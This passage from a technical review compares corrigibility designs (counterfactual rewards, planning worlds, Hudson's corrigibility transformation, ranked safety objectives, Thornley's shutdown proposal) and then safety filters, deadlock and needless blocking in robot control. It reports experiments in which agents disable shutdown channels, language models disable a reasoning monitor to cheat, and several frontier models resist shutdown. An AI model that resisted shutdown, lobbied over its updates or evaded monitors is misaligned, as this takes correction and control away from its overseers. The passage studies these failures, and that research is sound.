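The same formula would fix the factory agent's neglect. If the default policy is to build petrol cars without lobbying, the imagined update comes after step 6, and the agent's reward follows R_P for six steps and R_E from then on. Lobbying can't move the imagined date, so the agent has no reason to lobby. It also counts the electric cars it will build later, so it gives up 20 at step 3 to protect production worth about 48. At steps 5 and 6 it turns down the petrol equipment.

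In exchange, people lose much of their control. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the method is not useful if people want the real event to control the agent. Suppose people toss a coin after step 6 to choose between R_P and R_E. If the agent's model treats the toss as chance, I stays at one half even after the agent sees the result. A petrol car then scores 0 on average (2 under one payload, −2 under the other) and an electric car scores 1, so the agent builds electric cars whichever way the coin lands.

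Designers can fix this case by modelling the coin's result as a hidden fact about the starting state, which the agent learns when it sees the coin. But they can't do this for corrections that the agent's own misbehaviour provokes. If people send a new payload because the agent has started to dump waste in a river, the agent can reason that under the default policy there would have been no waste and no new payload. It would therefore ignore the correction when people need it most.

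### Rewarding only the cases that the agent cannot influence

The second remedy, the causal counterfactual, leaves people in control. The agent's reward depends on the real event, but only when something outside the agent's influence has determined it. At the concert, the human checks do this. The robot gets a reward of 1 for serving an adult whom a human has checked, -1 for serving a checked minor, and 0 for serving anyone a human has not checked.

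The agent must never be able to rule out that it is in one of the cases that count. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that once the real event is certain regardless of what the agent does, the agent follows the reward that belongs to that event. The wristband robot behaves as well as it did with the policy counterfactual.

In the factory, designers could let a sealed random device decide on the update in 1 per cent of runs, while people decide in the rest. The agent can't tell which kind of run it is in, and only the device's runs count towards the agent's reward, so it gains nothing by lobbying people. If the device switches to electric cars in half of its runs, the electric line is worth half of 48 at step 3, or about 24, which is more than the 20 that maintenance costs.

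Reducing the balancing term could not make the agent do maintenance without also making it lobby. Here, the new goal's weight in the agent's plans depends on how likely a device is to make the switch. The agent can't influence the device, so designers can raise that weight freely. But the agent prepares according to the device's odds, so it wastes effort if people are much less likely to make the switch than the device is.

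Like effective disbelief, the method has the drawback of making the agent indifferent to what happens in the cases that don't count. It also reduces the reward. When the robot has given a wristband to a guest who looks like an adult and has seen no correction, serving that guest is worth 2/299, or about 0.007, instead of 1. An agent that learns from experience would probably need far more experience as a result.

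### Editing the world in which the agent plans

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, changes the agent's model of the world instead of its reward. The agent learns from the real world, which he calls the learning world. At every step, it uses what it has learned to build a planning world, finds the best plan there, and takes that plan's first action in the real world. Designers deliberately make the planning world differ from the real one.

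Holtman draws both worlds as diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. An agent can gain from controlling an event only if a path of arrows runs from its actions through that event to its reward. If designers cut every such path, the agent is indifferent to the event. For a stop button, designers leave the button's effect out of the planning world, so the agent plans as if pressing the button would change nothing.

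For an input terminal, Holtman redirects the arrows so that the agent scores all future steps with the present payload. In his example, an agent can either make ten paperclips or enter a payload worth 10 to the power of 10,000. With the redirected arrows, an agent that enters that payload gives up ten paperclips and gains nothing.

Holtman says this agent acts exactly like his earlier agent with the balancing term, so it has the same side effects. But with this one, designers can see which arrow causes the neglect and draw a different one.

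For example, designers could give every future step in the planning world a 5 per cent chance of a permanent switch from R_P to R_E, with no arrow from the agent's actions to that chance. Holtman does not work through this version, but his rules allow designers to add such a node. In an endless run with a discount factor of 0.9, the working electric line would be worth about 25 at step 3, so the agent would do the maintenance. It would still lose a petrol car by lobbying and gain nothing, because its actions cannot change the 5 per cent chance. When people send a real payload, the next planning world starts from that payload, so people stay in control.

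This agent no longer satisfies S1, because it doesn't act as if its payload will last forever. But it can still satisfy S2, because its actions don't depend on who controls the terminal. In this example, designers can give up S1, which causes the neglect, without losing S2, which prevents lobbying.

People have to set the odds themselves, as with the flexibility penalty. At 3 per cent per step, the line would be worth only about 17, and the agent would let it break. At 5 per cent, the agent would still install the petrol equipment at step 6, expecting a net gain of about 51 instead of 88. It would reject the equipment only if people entered the actual date of the change.

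Designers can also edit the objects in the planning world if the agent's model lists them in readable form. Holtman suggests adding an imaginary barrier around the agent's computer, or giving the imagined people powerful weapons so the agent is less willing to start a fight. He warns that stronger imagined people could make the terminal agent more dangerous, because imagined attacks on the factory already brought back some lobbying in his 2020 model.

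This kind of layer can have side effects. Holtman proposes an interlock that stops the agent when its expected value exceeds a limit, in case its power grows too quickly. Suppose the limit is 300, and petrol production is worth 200, or 320 with the extra equipment. Because the planning world leaves out the interlock, the agent installs the equipment without foreseeing the stop, and the interlock shuts down a harmless factory. Designers could raise the limit, but the interlock would then also react later to dangerous growth.

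### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's design, called the corrigibility transformation, lets the agent refuse updates freely but rewards it more for accepting them. Each action has two parts: what the agent does, and whether it accepts an update that arrives while it does it. The reward is:

R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ, if the agent accepts

R_C = Q(s, a, refuse), if the agent refuses

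Q is the agent's prediction of the total reward it would get under its original goal if it took action a and refused any update. The bonus δ can be any positive number. The agent receives R_C as soon as it chooses an action, and ignores all later rewards. It still works towards long-term results because Q includes them.

Hudson tested this in a small grid world. To reach its goal, the agent has to cross two tiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of triggering a shutdown. One tile is the official shutdown channel and the other is unofficial. The agent can refuse only the official tile's signal. Each tile has a button that disables it. People want the agent to disable the unofficial tile, leave the official one alone, and accept a shutdown if it comes.

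The goal was worth 32, the discount factor was 0.95 and the bonus was 8. Each agent first learned from 512 demonstrations in which the demonstrator always refused shutdown, and then from 1,024 episodes of its own. Hudson repeated the training with 64 random seeds and compared five methods. The table gives percentages of the 64 runs.

| Training method | Accepted shutdown, both tiles on | Accepted shutdown, unofficial tile off | Reached goal, official tile off | Reached goal, both tiles off |
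|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary training | 6 | 8 | 98 | 100 |
| Reward of 2 for accepting | 6 | 8 | 97 | 98 |
| Reward of 128 for accepting | 9 | 9 | 98 | 98 |
| No ability to refuse | 0 | 2 | 63 | 100 |

The official tile sends its signal only 90 per cent of the time, so acceptance rates of 89 and 92 per cent are close to the maximum. However, the agent disabled the official tile in 2 of the 64 runs with both tiles on.

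The last row shows a risk of simply forcing an agent to obey. The agents that could not refuse disabled the official tile in 62 per cent of runs when both tiles were on, and in 80 per cent when the unofficial tile was off. They also did worse at the task in one of the two worlds without an official shutdown signal.

A second experiment with 32 seeds had a similar result. The agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted the update in 95 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents accepted it in about 5 per cent. Agents that could not refuse the update avoided supervised fruit, and Hudson found that they also picked a smaller amount of ripe fruit, even though picking it was harmless.

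Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, which had to cheat on impossible programming tasks while a monitor read their reasoning. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases, but in 1 per cent when a prompt described the transformed goal. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt also told the models not to disable the monitor, and that instruction alone might have worked just as well.

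Like Holtman's agent, a transformed factory agent would neglect the electric line and install the petrol equipment at step 6, but a flexibility penalty should work here too. Hudson proves that the method applies to any goal that places no value on its own survival, which includes a payload with a flexibility penalty. The agent would value the line as Holtman's agent does, so a penalty of about 4.2 per step would again be enough.

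The transformation has two practical advantages over the balancing term. It works for agents that learn without an explicit model of the world, although they need to refuse some updates during training to learn the value of refusing. It can also be extended to penalise creating any sub-agent that would not accept updates itself. In the factory, this would rule out the petrol line that nobody can stop. However, the proof assumes that designers already know which actions create agents that would not accept updates.

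Hudson notes that the transformation still doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates when it can do so at no loss to itself. People therefore have to make sure that interfering with the channel always leaves the agent worse off, as with Holtman's stop button.

### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order:

1. Deference: the agent earns 1 for waiting for approval of a proposed action, and loses 1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
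2. Access to the switch: the agent loses reward for changing the probability that a shutdown would work.
3. Truthfulness: the agent earns 1 if everything it says is true, and loses 1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: the agent loses reward for changing a set of auxiliary abilities, as in attainable utility preservation.
5. Task reward.

The agent adds up all five, with weights α₁ to α₅ that are far enough apart for safety to win any conflict. For the last two objectives, the condition is:

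α₄ × |c| > 2B × α₅

B is the largest possible size of the task reward, so no action can improve it by more than 2B. c sets the smallest impact that outweighs that gain. If B is 1 and |c| is 0.01, low impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy is always to wait for approval, preserve the switch, tell the truth, cause no measured impact and pursue the task only within those limits.

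Even under the first objective, the factory agent would ask for approval at each of its 25 steps, including when it builds the same cars as before. If people only want an agent that doesn't resist correction, most of these requests are a side effect.

The ranking restricts the agent much more when it can rarely satisfy a higher objective in full. Suppose that the only auxiliary ability is the share of the steel stock that remains, and that a step of production uses 2 per cent of it. If full production earns a task reward of 1, α₄ is 201 and α₅ is 1, then production incurs an impact penalty of 201 × 0.02, or about 4. This is more than the reward, so the agent prefers to do nothing. Approval doesn't help, because the penalty applies to approved actions too.

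Truthfulness can have a similar effect. With α₃ at 202, a forecast that has a 1 per cent chance of being false reduces the expected score by 2 × 0.01 × 202, or about 4, which is more than any task gain. An agent that says nothing counts as truthful, so it would withhold the forecast.

Designers could restore production by allowing some impact, for example up to 5 per cent of the stock per step, and penalising only the impact above that limit. This weakens the guarantee, because small impacts add up. An agent that used 5 per cent of the remaining steel at every step would use about half the original stock in 14 steps.

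A far-sighted agent has a reason to maintain the electric line if the line is one of the auxiliary abilities. Nayebi compares the state before and after each step, so a breakdown counts as an impact even if it would have happened without the agent acting. The original form of attainable utility preservation doesn't count such a breakdown. But with Nayebi's comparison, the agent would also resist harmless changes, such as people selling tools they no longer need.

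The proof for many steps does not cover far-sighted agents. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ ÷ (1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. One margin is smaller than α₄, while the sum is larger than 4α₄ because the three higher weights each exceed α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a low γ discounts a breakdown seven steps away to less than a four-millionth of its size, so the agent would let the line break unless low impact had millions of times the weight of the task.

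### Ignoring how long a run lasts

Thornley's proposal is specifically about shutdown. It responds to a theorem, which Thorstad restates, about an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or make it less likely that anybody presses it. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome where it keeps running, and will reliably press the button if it prefers the one where it is shut down.

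Thornley proposes removing that preference. The agent compares only trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens in a run. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that people will shut down the factory after 6 steps, and that it otherwise runs for 25. The agent can reduce that chance to 10 per cent by giving up one petrol car. An ordinary agent would do this, because it raises expected output from 155 cars to 230. For Thornley's agent, the sacrifice means 59 cars instead of 60 in a short run, and 249 instead of 250 in a long one. It is worse off in both cases, so it doesn't try to influence the shutdown decision.

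This protection does not cover changes of goal. An update from petrol to electric cars does not change the length of the run, so the agent can compare early and late updates and has a reason to lobby over the timing. People would instead have to shut the agent down and start a new one with the new goal. The old agent would have no reason to leave its successor a working electric-car line unless its own reward included a flexibility penalty.

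Hudson objects that the proposal falls short of corrigibility, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. Suppose the command has arrived and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The agent can do a job that earns 10 either way, or one that earns 30 only if it survives. If it gives short and long runs equal weight whatever their probability, the second job counts as 15, so the agent chooses it even though it will almost certainly shut down and earn nothing. The same weighting would make a flexibility penalty work, because the agent would protect the electric line even if it expected to be off long before the line could break.

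Usefulness suffers when a better result takes longer, as it did for the neutral coin collectors of Cullen and colleagues.

Thorstad doubts this sacrifice is necessary. Unlike Thornley, he allows an agent to cause its own shutdown, since this may be good if the agent is about to do great harm. He asks whether anyone has shown that his narrower requirement, which covers only existential catastrophes, is hard to meet.

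Thorstad thinks the theorem doesn't show this, because the theorem assumes that an agent is indifferent to having tampered with the button. He describes a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when its owner asks. An agent could similarly prefer to carry on until people tell it to stop, and then prefer to stop. It would not have to ignore the length of a run, and could collect all the coins until somebody asked it to stop.

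The experimental evidence is also limited. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

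Thorstad points out that nothing harmful was at stake in this test, and that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. This is a good reason to try clear instructions before adding a layer that greatly reduces the agent's flexibility. But instructions don't guarantee compliance, because small changes in wording had large effects, and nobody knows how models would respond if much more were at stake.

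### Comparing the designs

In theory, a planning world with fixed odds of a change comes closest to satisfying all four questions, but the case for it rests on a calculation. Designers who want a method that researchers have already used to train agents could start with the corrigibility transformation and add a flexibility penalty to the original goal. In the table, "proved" means a theorem under stated conditions, "simulated" means a test in a toy world, and "argued" means reasoning from the definition alone.

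| Design | Does its task well? | Maintains what people will need? | Avoids wasted preparation? | Leaves the decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing term | Yes, for the current payload (proved) | Only with a flexibility penalty (simulated) | No (simulated) | Yes, apart from indirect incentives (proved) |
| Policy counterfactual | Yes, at the concert (proved) | Yes (argued) | Yes, if the real decision matches the imagined one (argued) | Yes, but may ignore the real decision (proved; argued) |
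| Causal counterfactual | Yes, at the concert (proved) | Yes, if the device's odds are high enough (argued) | Only if the device's odds are realistic (argued) | Yes (proved) |
| Planning world, present payload kept | Yes, like the balancing term (argued) | Only with a flexibility penalty (argued) | No (argued) | Yes, apart from indirect incentives (proved) |
| Planning world, fixed odds of change | Yes (argued) | Yes, if the odds are high enough (argued) | Only if the odds are realistic (argued) | Yes, apart from indirect incentives (argued) |
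| Corrigibility transformation | Yes, until the first request (proved, simulated) | Only with a flexibility penalty (argued) | No (argued) | Yes, if interference has a cost (proved, simulated) |
| Five ranked objectives | Only within the limits set by the other four (proved) | Only if far-sighted, with the equipment on the list (argued) | No, it also preserves what nobody needs (argued) | Yes, for one step or a very short-sighted agent (proved) |
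| Same-length comparisons | Less well if better results take longer (simulated) | Only with a flexibility penalty (argued) | No (argued) | Shutdown yes, change of goal no (argued) |

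## Widening an action filter until it blocks only unsafe actions

A safety filter acts only after the agent has chosen an action, unlike the designs compared so far. At every time step, it tests whether the system could still stay safe after that action, and replaces the action if not. Its most visible side effect is the needless block, in which it replaces an action that would not have violated the safety property.

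### What the filter tests at each step

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides every filter into a monitor, an intervention and a fallback policy. The fallback is a strategy for staying safe, such as full braking. The monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action. If it would not, the intervention switches to the fallback or picks a similar action that passes the check. The fallback may never run, but it has to remain available. If it works now and every action that gets through leaves it working, it will work at every later step.

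Four definitions make this precise:

- The failure set, F, contains every state that must never occur, such as a vehicle touching a wall.
- The largest safe set, Ω*, contains every state from which some policy can avoid F forever.
- The safe actions in a state are those after which every possible next state lies in Ω*.
- A perfect safety filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

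A state can lie outside both F and Ω*. For example, a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to turn away has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes such states as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, and proposes filters based on the same principle for conversations with generative AI.

Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter exists in theory. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that using one does not reduce a learning agent's long-run performance. For most robots, however, nobody can compute a perfect filter, so practical filters usually block some safe actions too.

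### A cart in front of a wall

Suppose a cart in the car factory carries parts towards a wall 25 metres away. It is moving at its top speed of 5 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 2.5 metres per second every second. At speed v, it needs v² ÷ 5 metres to stop, so Ω* contains every combination of speed v and distance d to the wall for which v² ÷ 5 ≤ d.

The agent always proposes full speed, and the filter checks ten times a second. At full speed, the cart needs 5 metres to stop. When the cart is 5.6 metres from the wall, another step at full speed would take it to 5.1 metres, where it could still stop in time, so the filter allows the action. At 5.4 metres, the same action would take the cart to 4.9 metres, where it could no longer avoid hitting the wall, so the filter brakes.

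Now suppose the designers of a second filter assume that the brakes are only half as strong.

| | Perfect filter | Over-cautious filter |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed allowed at 10 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Top speed allowed at 5 m | 5 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
| Top speed allowed at 2 m | 3.2 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| Top speed allowed at 1 m | 2.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| Time to reach the wall | 6 s | 7 s |

Without a filter, the cart would hit the wall after 5 seconds. With the perfect filter, it drives for 4 seconds and brakes for 2, so safety takes away 1 second of driving. With the over-cautious filter, it drives for 3 seconds and brakes for 4, losing 1 more second of driving than safety requires.

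### Value-based and rollout-based monitoring

A value-based monitor looks up a number, V, for the state that the proposed action would lead to. V is the smallest margin to failure the system will ever have from that state, given the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. For the cart, V = d − v² ÷ 5, the distance left over after full braking. The filter intervenes if V is negative.

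For systems without such a simple formula, designers can use reachability analysis, which computes V backwards in time:

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) }

Here g(x) is the margin in the current state, u is the control, w is the disturbance and f gives the next state. The calculation starts with V = g at the final step. Each round then extends the horizon by one step, until V stops changing. Ω* is the set of states where V is at least zero.

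A rollout-based monitor checks only the current situation. It simulates taking the proposed action for one step and then switching to the fallback. It allows the action if the simulated path avoids failure and reaches a known safe condition, such as standstill, within a fixed time called the horizon.

### Safe sets that are too small

Finding some safe set is easy. A robot in an empty spot can stay safe forever by never moving, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may not find such a robot useful. They also describe prototype driverless cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

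Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is at least zero inside a chosen safe set. The filter picks the action closest to the agent's proposal that keeps h from falling too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α sets how quickly the system may approach the edge of the set. Designers have no general method for finding a good h, and the set that h describes may be much smaller than Ω*.

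In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a poor choice. In their test, a point moves along a line and has to stay between −1 and 1, with an acceleration of at most 1 in either direction. The reward increases towards two targets outside this range, so the agent always has a reason to press against the boundary. One of the filters ignores the acceleration limit and caps the speed at a constant, also written α, times the distance to the boundary.

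With α at 0.5, the agent's average return was −241, versus −219 for the ideal controller. The stopping distance in this test is v² ÷ 2, so the point could safely move at a speed of 1 when it was 0.5 from a limit, but the filter allowed only 0.25. With α at 3, the return rose to −187, but every run broke the limits. That filter allows a speed of three times the distance, which is too fast to stop in time when the distance is above about 0.22.

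Reachability analysis avoids both errors by computing the largest safe set. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. With 100 grid points per variable, a six-variable grid has a trillion points.

For larger systems, engineers can train a neural network to approximate V, as Zhang and colleagues did without a model of the system. In the test on the line, their filter reached a return of −221 with no violations from safe starting states. They also tested it on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk without entering protected areas. The robot stayed out of them in 99.95 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent without a filter, and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return. Two equally safe barrier filters kept only 86 and 90 per cent. But a barrier filter with a looser setting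 also kept 97 per cent and was safe in 99.71 per cent of runs, so better tuning could achieve much of the gain.

### Wide margins for model error

A filter that has to withstand every disturbance up to some bound must be designed for the worst one. It therefore blocks some actions that would have been harmless, and it blocks more of them when the bound is wider. For example, the designers of the over-cautious cart may have allowed for oil on the floor.

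Data can narrow the bound. If tests show that the cart always slows by at least 2.2 metres per second every second, the filter can start braking 5.7 metres from the wall instead of 10. The trip then takes 6.14 seconds, and the side effect falls from 1 second to 0.14. Oh and colleagues describe a method by Akametalu and colleagues that learns the disturbance with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. The filter then needs to guard against a large disturbance only where one is still plausible given the data.

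People's movements are harder to bound. If a robot's designers assume that anyone nearby might move in the worst possible way, the robot may find no safe path through a crowd and stop, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. Some filters narrow this assumption using data on how people behave. Hsu and colleagues warn that such filters usually no longer guarantee safety for all time unless designers make further assumptions about human behaviour.

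A filter also needs a margin when the surroundings are unknown. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter for a robot in an unmapped but static environment. It blocks any action that would prevent the robot from stopping within the space it already knows to be free. This filter would limit the cart to 2.5 metres per second if its sensors reached only 1.25 metres, but would let it drive at full speed if they reached 5 metres. A longer-range sensor reduces needless blocks without weakening the filter's assumptions about what lies out of view.

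### Short horizons and early switches

Rollout-based filters can also block a safe action because they end the simulation too soon. With a 1-second horizon, the simulation shows the cart stopping only if it starts at 2.5 metres per second or less. The filter would enforce that limit even 25 metres from the wall, and the trip would take 10.5 seconds. Extending the horizon to just over 2 seconds would remove the limit.

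Another cause is the moment at which the simulation switches to the fallback. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three methods:

- Backup control barrier functions keep the system in states from which the fallback would work immediately.
- Model predictive shielding simulates the agent's controller for one time step and then the fallback.
- Gatekeeper tries many switching times and uses the latest one that works.

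The first two can block an agent that would be safe if it kept going. In one simulation, a robot must reach a goal along a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback is to hide in a pocket in the wall. At some point the robot may be too far from the pocket to get back in time, but close enough to the goal to reach it before the obstacle comes. A filter that tests only an early switch to the fallback sends the robot back to the pocket long before it gets that far. After the obstacle's first pass, Gatekeeper allows the robot to go to the goal.

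In the other simulation, a car drives along a clear highway lane with a moving obstacle in the next lane. The fallback is to change to an empty lane farther over. The first two methods triggered this lane change even though the car could safely have continued straight. The table gives averages over five trials.

| | Backup barrier function | Model predictive shielding | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
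| Corridor: steps left to the agent's controller | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Corridor: reached the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Highway: steps left to the agent's controller | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the agent in control wherever model predictive shielding does. Gatekeeper needs more simulation, which took about 11 milliseconds per step in the corridor, compared with 1.3 for shielding. Running the simulations in parallel reduced this to 1.3. Gatekeeper's advantage largely disappears if its search covers too short a period or tries too few switching times, and a poor fallback makes all three methods over-cautious. Gatekeeper also has to predict the actions of the agent's controller several seconds ahead, which may be difficult if the agent is still learning.

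### Deadlock

A filter can prevent an agent from finishing its task even if every intervention is justified. Suppose a round pillar stands between the cart and its goal. The task controller steers straight at the goal, and the filter removes the part of the movement that would hit the pillar. If the goal is directly behind the pillar, the filter removes the whole movement and the cart stands still. This satisfies the safety property, which does not require the cart to reach the goal.

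*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that this can happen with a single round obstacle and a robot that can move immediately in any direction. The paper studies a common design that computes each action by solving one optimisation problem, with safety as a strict constraint and progress towards the goal as a flexible one. In the simulation, the robot stopped at the edge of the obstacle farthest from the goal, and it failed to reach the goal even when it started well away from the obstacle.

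A small push would not have freed the robot, because its resting point was stable. The controller measured progress with a function that weighted sideways errors six times as heavily as errors along the line through the obstacle and the goal. When the robot drifted sideways, the controller steered it back toward that line more strongly than the curve of the obstacle led it away. With equal weights, a small drift would have taken the robot around the obstacle.

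Reis and colleagues therefore let the optimisation rotate the progress function near the obstacle, so that the direction of progress never points straight into it. They prove that this removes every resting point on the edge of a convex obstacle without relaxing the safety condition. In simulations from the same starting points, every path reached the goal.

Resting points can also occur away from an obstacle. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) gives another modified optimisation that removes all resting points inside the safe set, but only some of those on its edge. For filters that plan ahead with a model, *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a requirement that the system converge on its target, and demonstrates it on a driver-assistance system that must follow a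 reference path.

### Chattering

In other cases, the agent keeps moving but makes little progress. It heads for the edge of the safe set, the filter pushes it back, and it heads for the edge again. Engineers call this chattering. Hsu and colleagues point out that even a perfect filter can cause chattering, because the filter does nothing until the agent is about to leave Ω*.

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) explains that chattering can also endanger safety. A filter's guarantee depends on a model of the system and a bound on the model's error. If engineers did not test rapid back-and-forth commands when they fitted the model, the real error during chattering may exceed the bound.

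The filters they studied plan a safe path at every step but try to keep only the next action close to the agent's proposal. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues include later actions as well. Their filter chooses the safe plan that minimises

Σ w(j) × |π(x_j) − u_j|², summed over the next M steps

where π(x_j) is the action the agent would propose j steps from now, u_j is the action in the filter's plan, and w(j) is a weight. With M = 1 this is the usual filter. With a larger M, the filter makes a small correction early if that avoids large ones later.

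On a small real drone, looking 10 steps ahead reduced the average size of the oscillation from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The new filter chooses among the same safe plans as the old one, so it keeps the guarantee as long as the model error stays within its bound. It sometimes alters an action that was still safe, but these needless interventions are few and small, and the drone moves more smoothly. Penalising every rapid change of command would also reduce chattering, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reject this because it would interfere with an agent that makes quick, safe movements far from any limit.

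### When widening becomes unsafe

Widening a filter is safe until the estimated safe set includes states that are actually unsafe. Overestimating the safe set is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the cart's designers estimate its braking at 2 metres per second every second, when it is really 2.5, the trip takes 0.25 seconds longer than necessary. If they estimate it at 3, the filter starts braking 4.2 metres from the wall instead of 5, and the cart hits the wall at about 2 metres per second.

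Exact reachability analysis guards against this by assuming the worst disturbance within the bound. A neural approximation of V lacks this protection. Zhang and colleagues can add a safety margin to the learned value, but they say their filter has no formal guarantee. The filter was also sensitive to a training setting, the maximum weight on unsafe actions. In the test on the line, halving this weight left 99.99 per cent of runs safe, but cutting it to a quarter left only 0.01 per cent safe.

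Having a neural network suggest a fallback, then simulating that fallback before relying on it, is safer than trusting a learned value. If the suggestion is poor, the simulation fails and the filter blocks more than necessary, so the error reduces flexibility instead of safety. In two simulated driving tasks run by Oh and colleagues, a filter that trusted the learned value let some violations through, while one that simulated the learned fallback until the car stopped let none through in five training runs of each task.

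The simulation is reliable only if its model is accurate. Designers can simulate every outcome within the error bound instead of a single path, but this blocks more actions needlessly, and the bound may still be wrong. If the cart's filter relies on braking of at least 2.2 and a wet floor reduces it to 2, the cart hits the wall at about 1.5 metres per second. Bounds learned from data are especially likely to be wrong in conditions that the data did not include. Hsu and colleagues describe one safeguard, in which the robot keeps measuring how well its learned predictions fit what it observes. The cart could, for example, return to the wider margin as soon as it brakes less well than expected.

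A filter also needs a rule for states outside Ω*, where no action is safe. Zhang and colleagues train theirs to choose the action with the least predicted harm. When they pushed the simulated humanoid towards a protected area, it sometimes fell away from the area instead of keeping its balance. The filtered robot stayed out in 85 per cent of runs, compared with 22 per cent without a filter. In the runs where every method failed, it entered the area about 40 per cent less deeply on average than the unfiltered robot.

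## Training the agent with the filter in place

Even a perfect filter can leave an agent with a poor result, because it checks only whether each action is safe and doesn't improve a plan that works badly under the filter. Designers can avoid this problem by training the agent with the filter in place instead of adding it afterward.

Suppose the cart from the factory can reach its destination through a 40-metre aisle where people work, or by a 60-metre detour. At 5 metres per second, the aisle would take 8 seconds and the detour 12, but the filter limits the cart to 2.5 metres per second in the aisle, so the aisle takes 16. An agent trained without the filter chooses the aisle and proposes full speed throughout. At ten checks a second, the filter overrides it 160 times. An agent trained with the filter takes the detour. The filter therefore adds 4 seconds to the fastest trip (12 − 8), and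 training without it adds another 4 (16 − 12).

### Treating the filter as part of the world

Oh and colleagues give the conditions under which training with a filter removes this side effect completely. They treat the filter as part of the agent's environment. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter lets through when the agent proposes a in state s. The filtered world then has these transition probabilities and rewards:

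P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

P and r are the probabilities and rewards of the real world. The agent needs no information about the filter, which affects it in the same way as friction or the weight of its load. The theorem has three parts:

- Whatever policies the agent tries during training, it never leaves Ω*, the largest safe set.
- Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary discounted problems with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered world.
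- If a policy comes within ε of the best value in the filtered world, the same policy run through the same filter comes within ε of the best safe policy in the real world.

The agent stays safe during training because it starts in Ω* and a perfect filter, by definition, only lets through actions that keep it there. Training converges because the filtered world is an ordinary decision problem with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so existing convergence proofs apply.

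The proof of optimality starts with the best value in the filtered world, which satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The best safe value in the real world satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged. As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, so both maxima cover the same options. Suppose that near a wall the agent can propose driving slowly, braking or driving at full speed. Driving slowly is worth 3, braking is worth 1, and the filter turns full speed into braking. The three proposals are then worth 3, 1 and 1 in the filtered world, and the two safe actions are worth 3 and 1 in the real one, so the best value is 3 in both. The best values in the two worlds satisfy the same equation, which has only one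 solution because of discounting, so they agree in every state of Ω*.

Running a policy through the filter in the real world produces the same actions and rewards as running it in the filtered world, so its value is the same in both. If it falls short of the best by ε in one world, it does so in the other as well.

### What the theorem assumes

Several of the assumptions are mild. Rewards must be bounded, and the sets of states and actions must meet some technical conditions. The algorithm's own requirements, such as enough exploration, must also hold with the filter in place. The assumption that the world and the filter never change is more restrictive, since brakes wear out and people move shelves.

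Every training episode must also start inside Ω*, because no filter can guarantee safety from outside it. The most demanding assumption is that the filter is perfect, since nobody can compute a perfect filter for most robots.

If the filter is over-cautious, the same reasoning shows only that the agent can match the best policy the filter allows. The cart whose designers underestimated its brakes would still take 7 seconds to reach the wall instead of 6, however long it trained. Training with the filter can correct an agent's poor planning around it, but can't recover the performance lost when the filter blocks safe actions. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend using the most permissive safe filter available.

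### Two driving tasks in Safety Gymnasium

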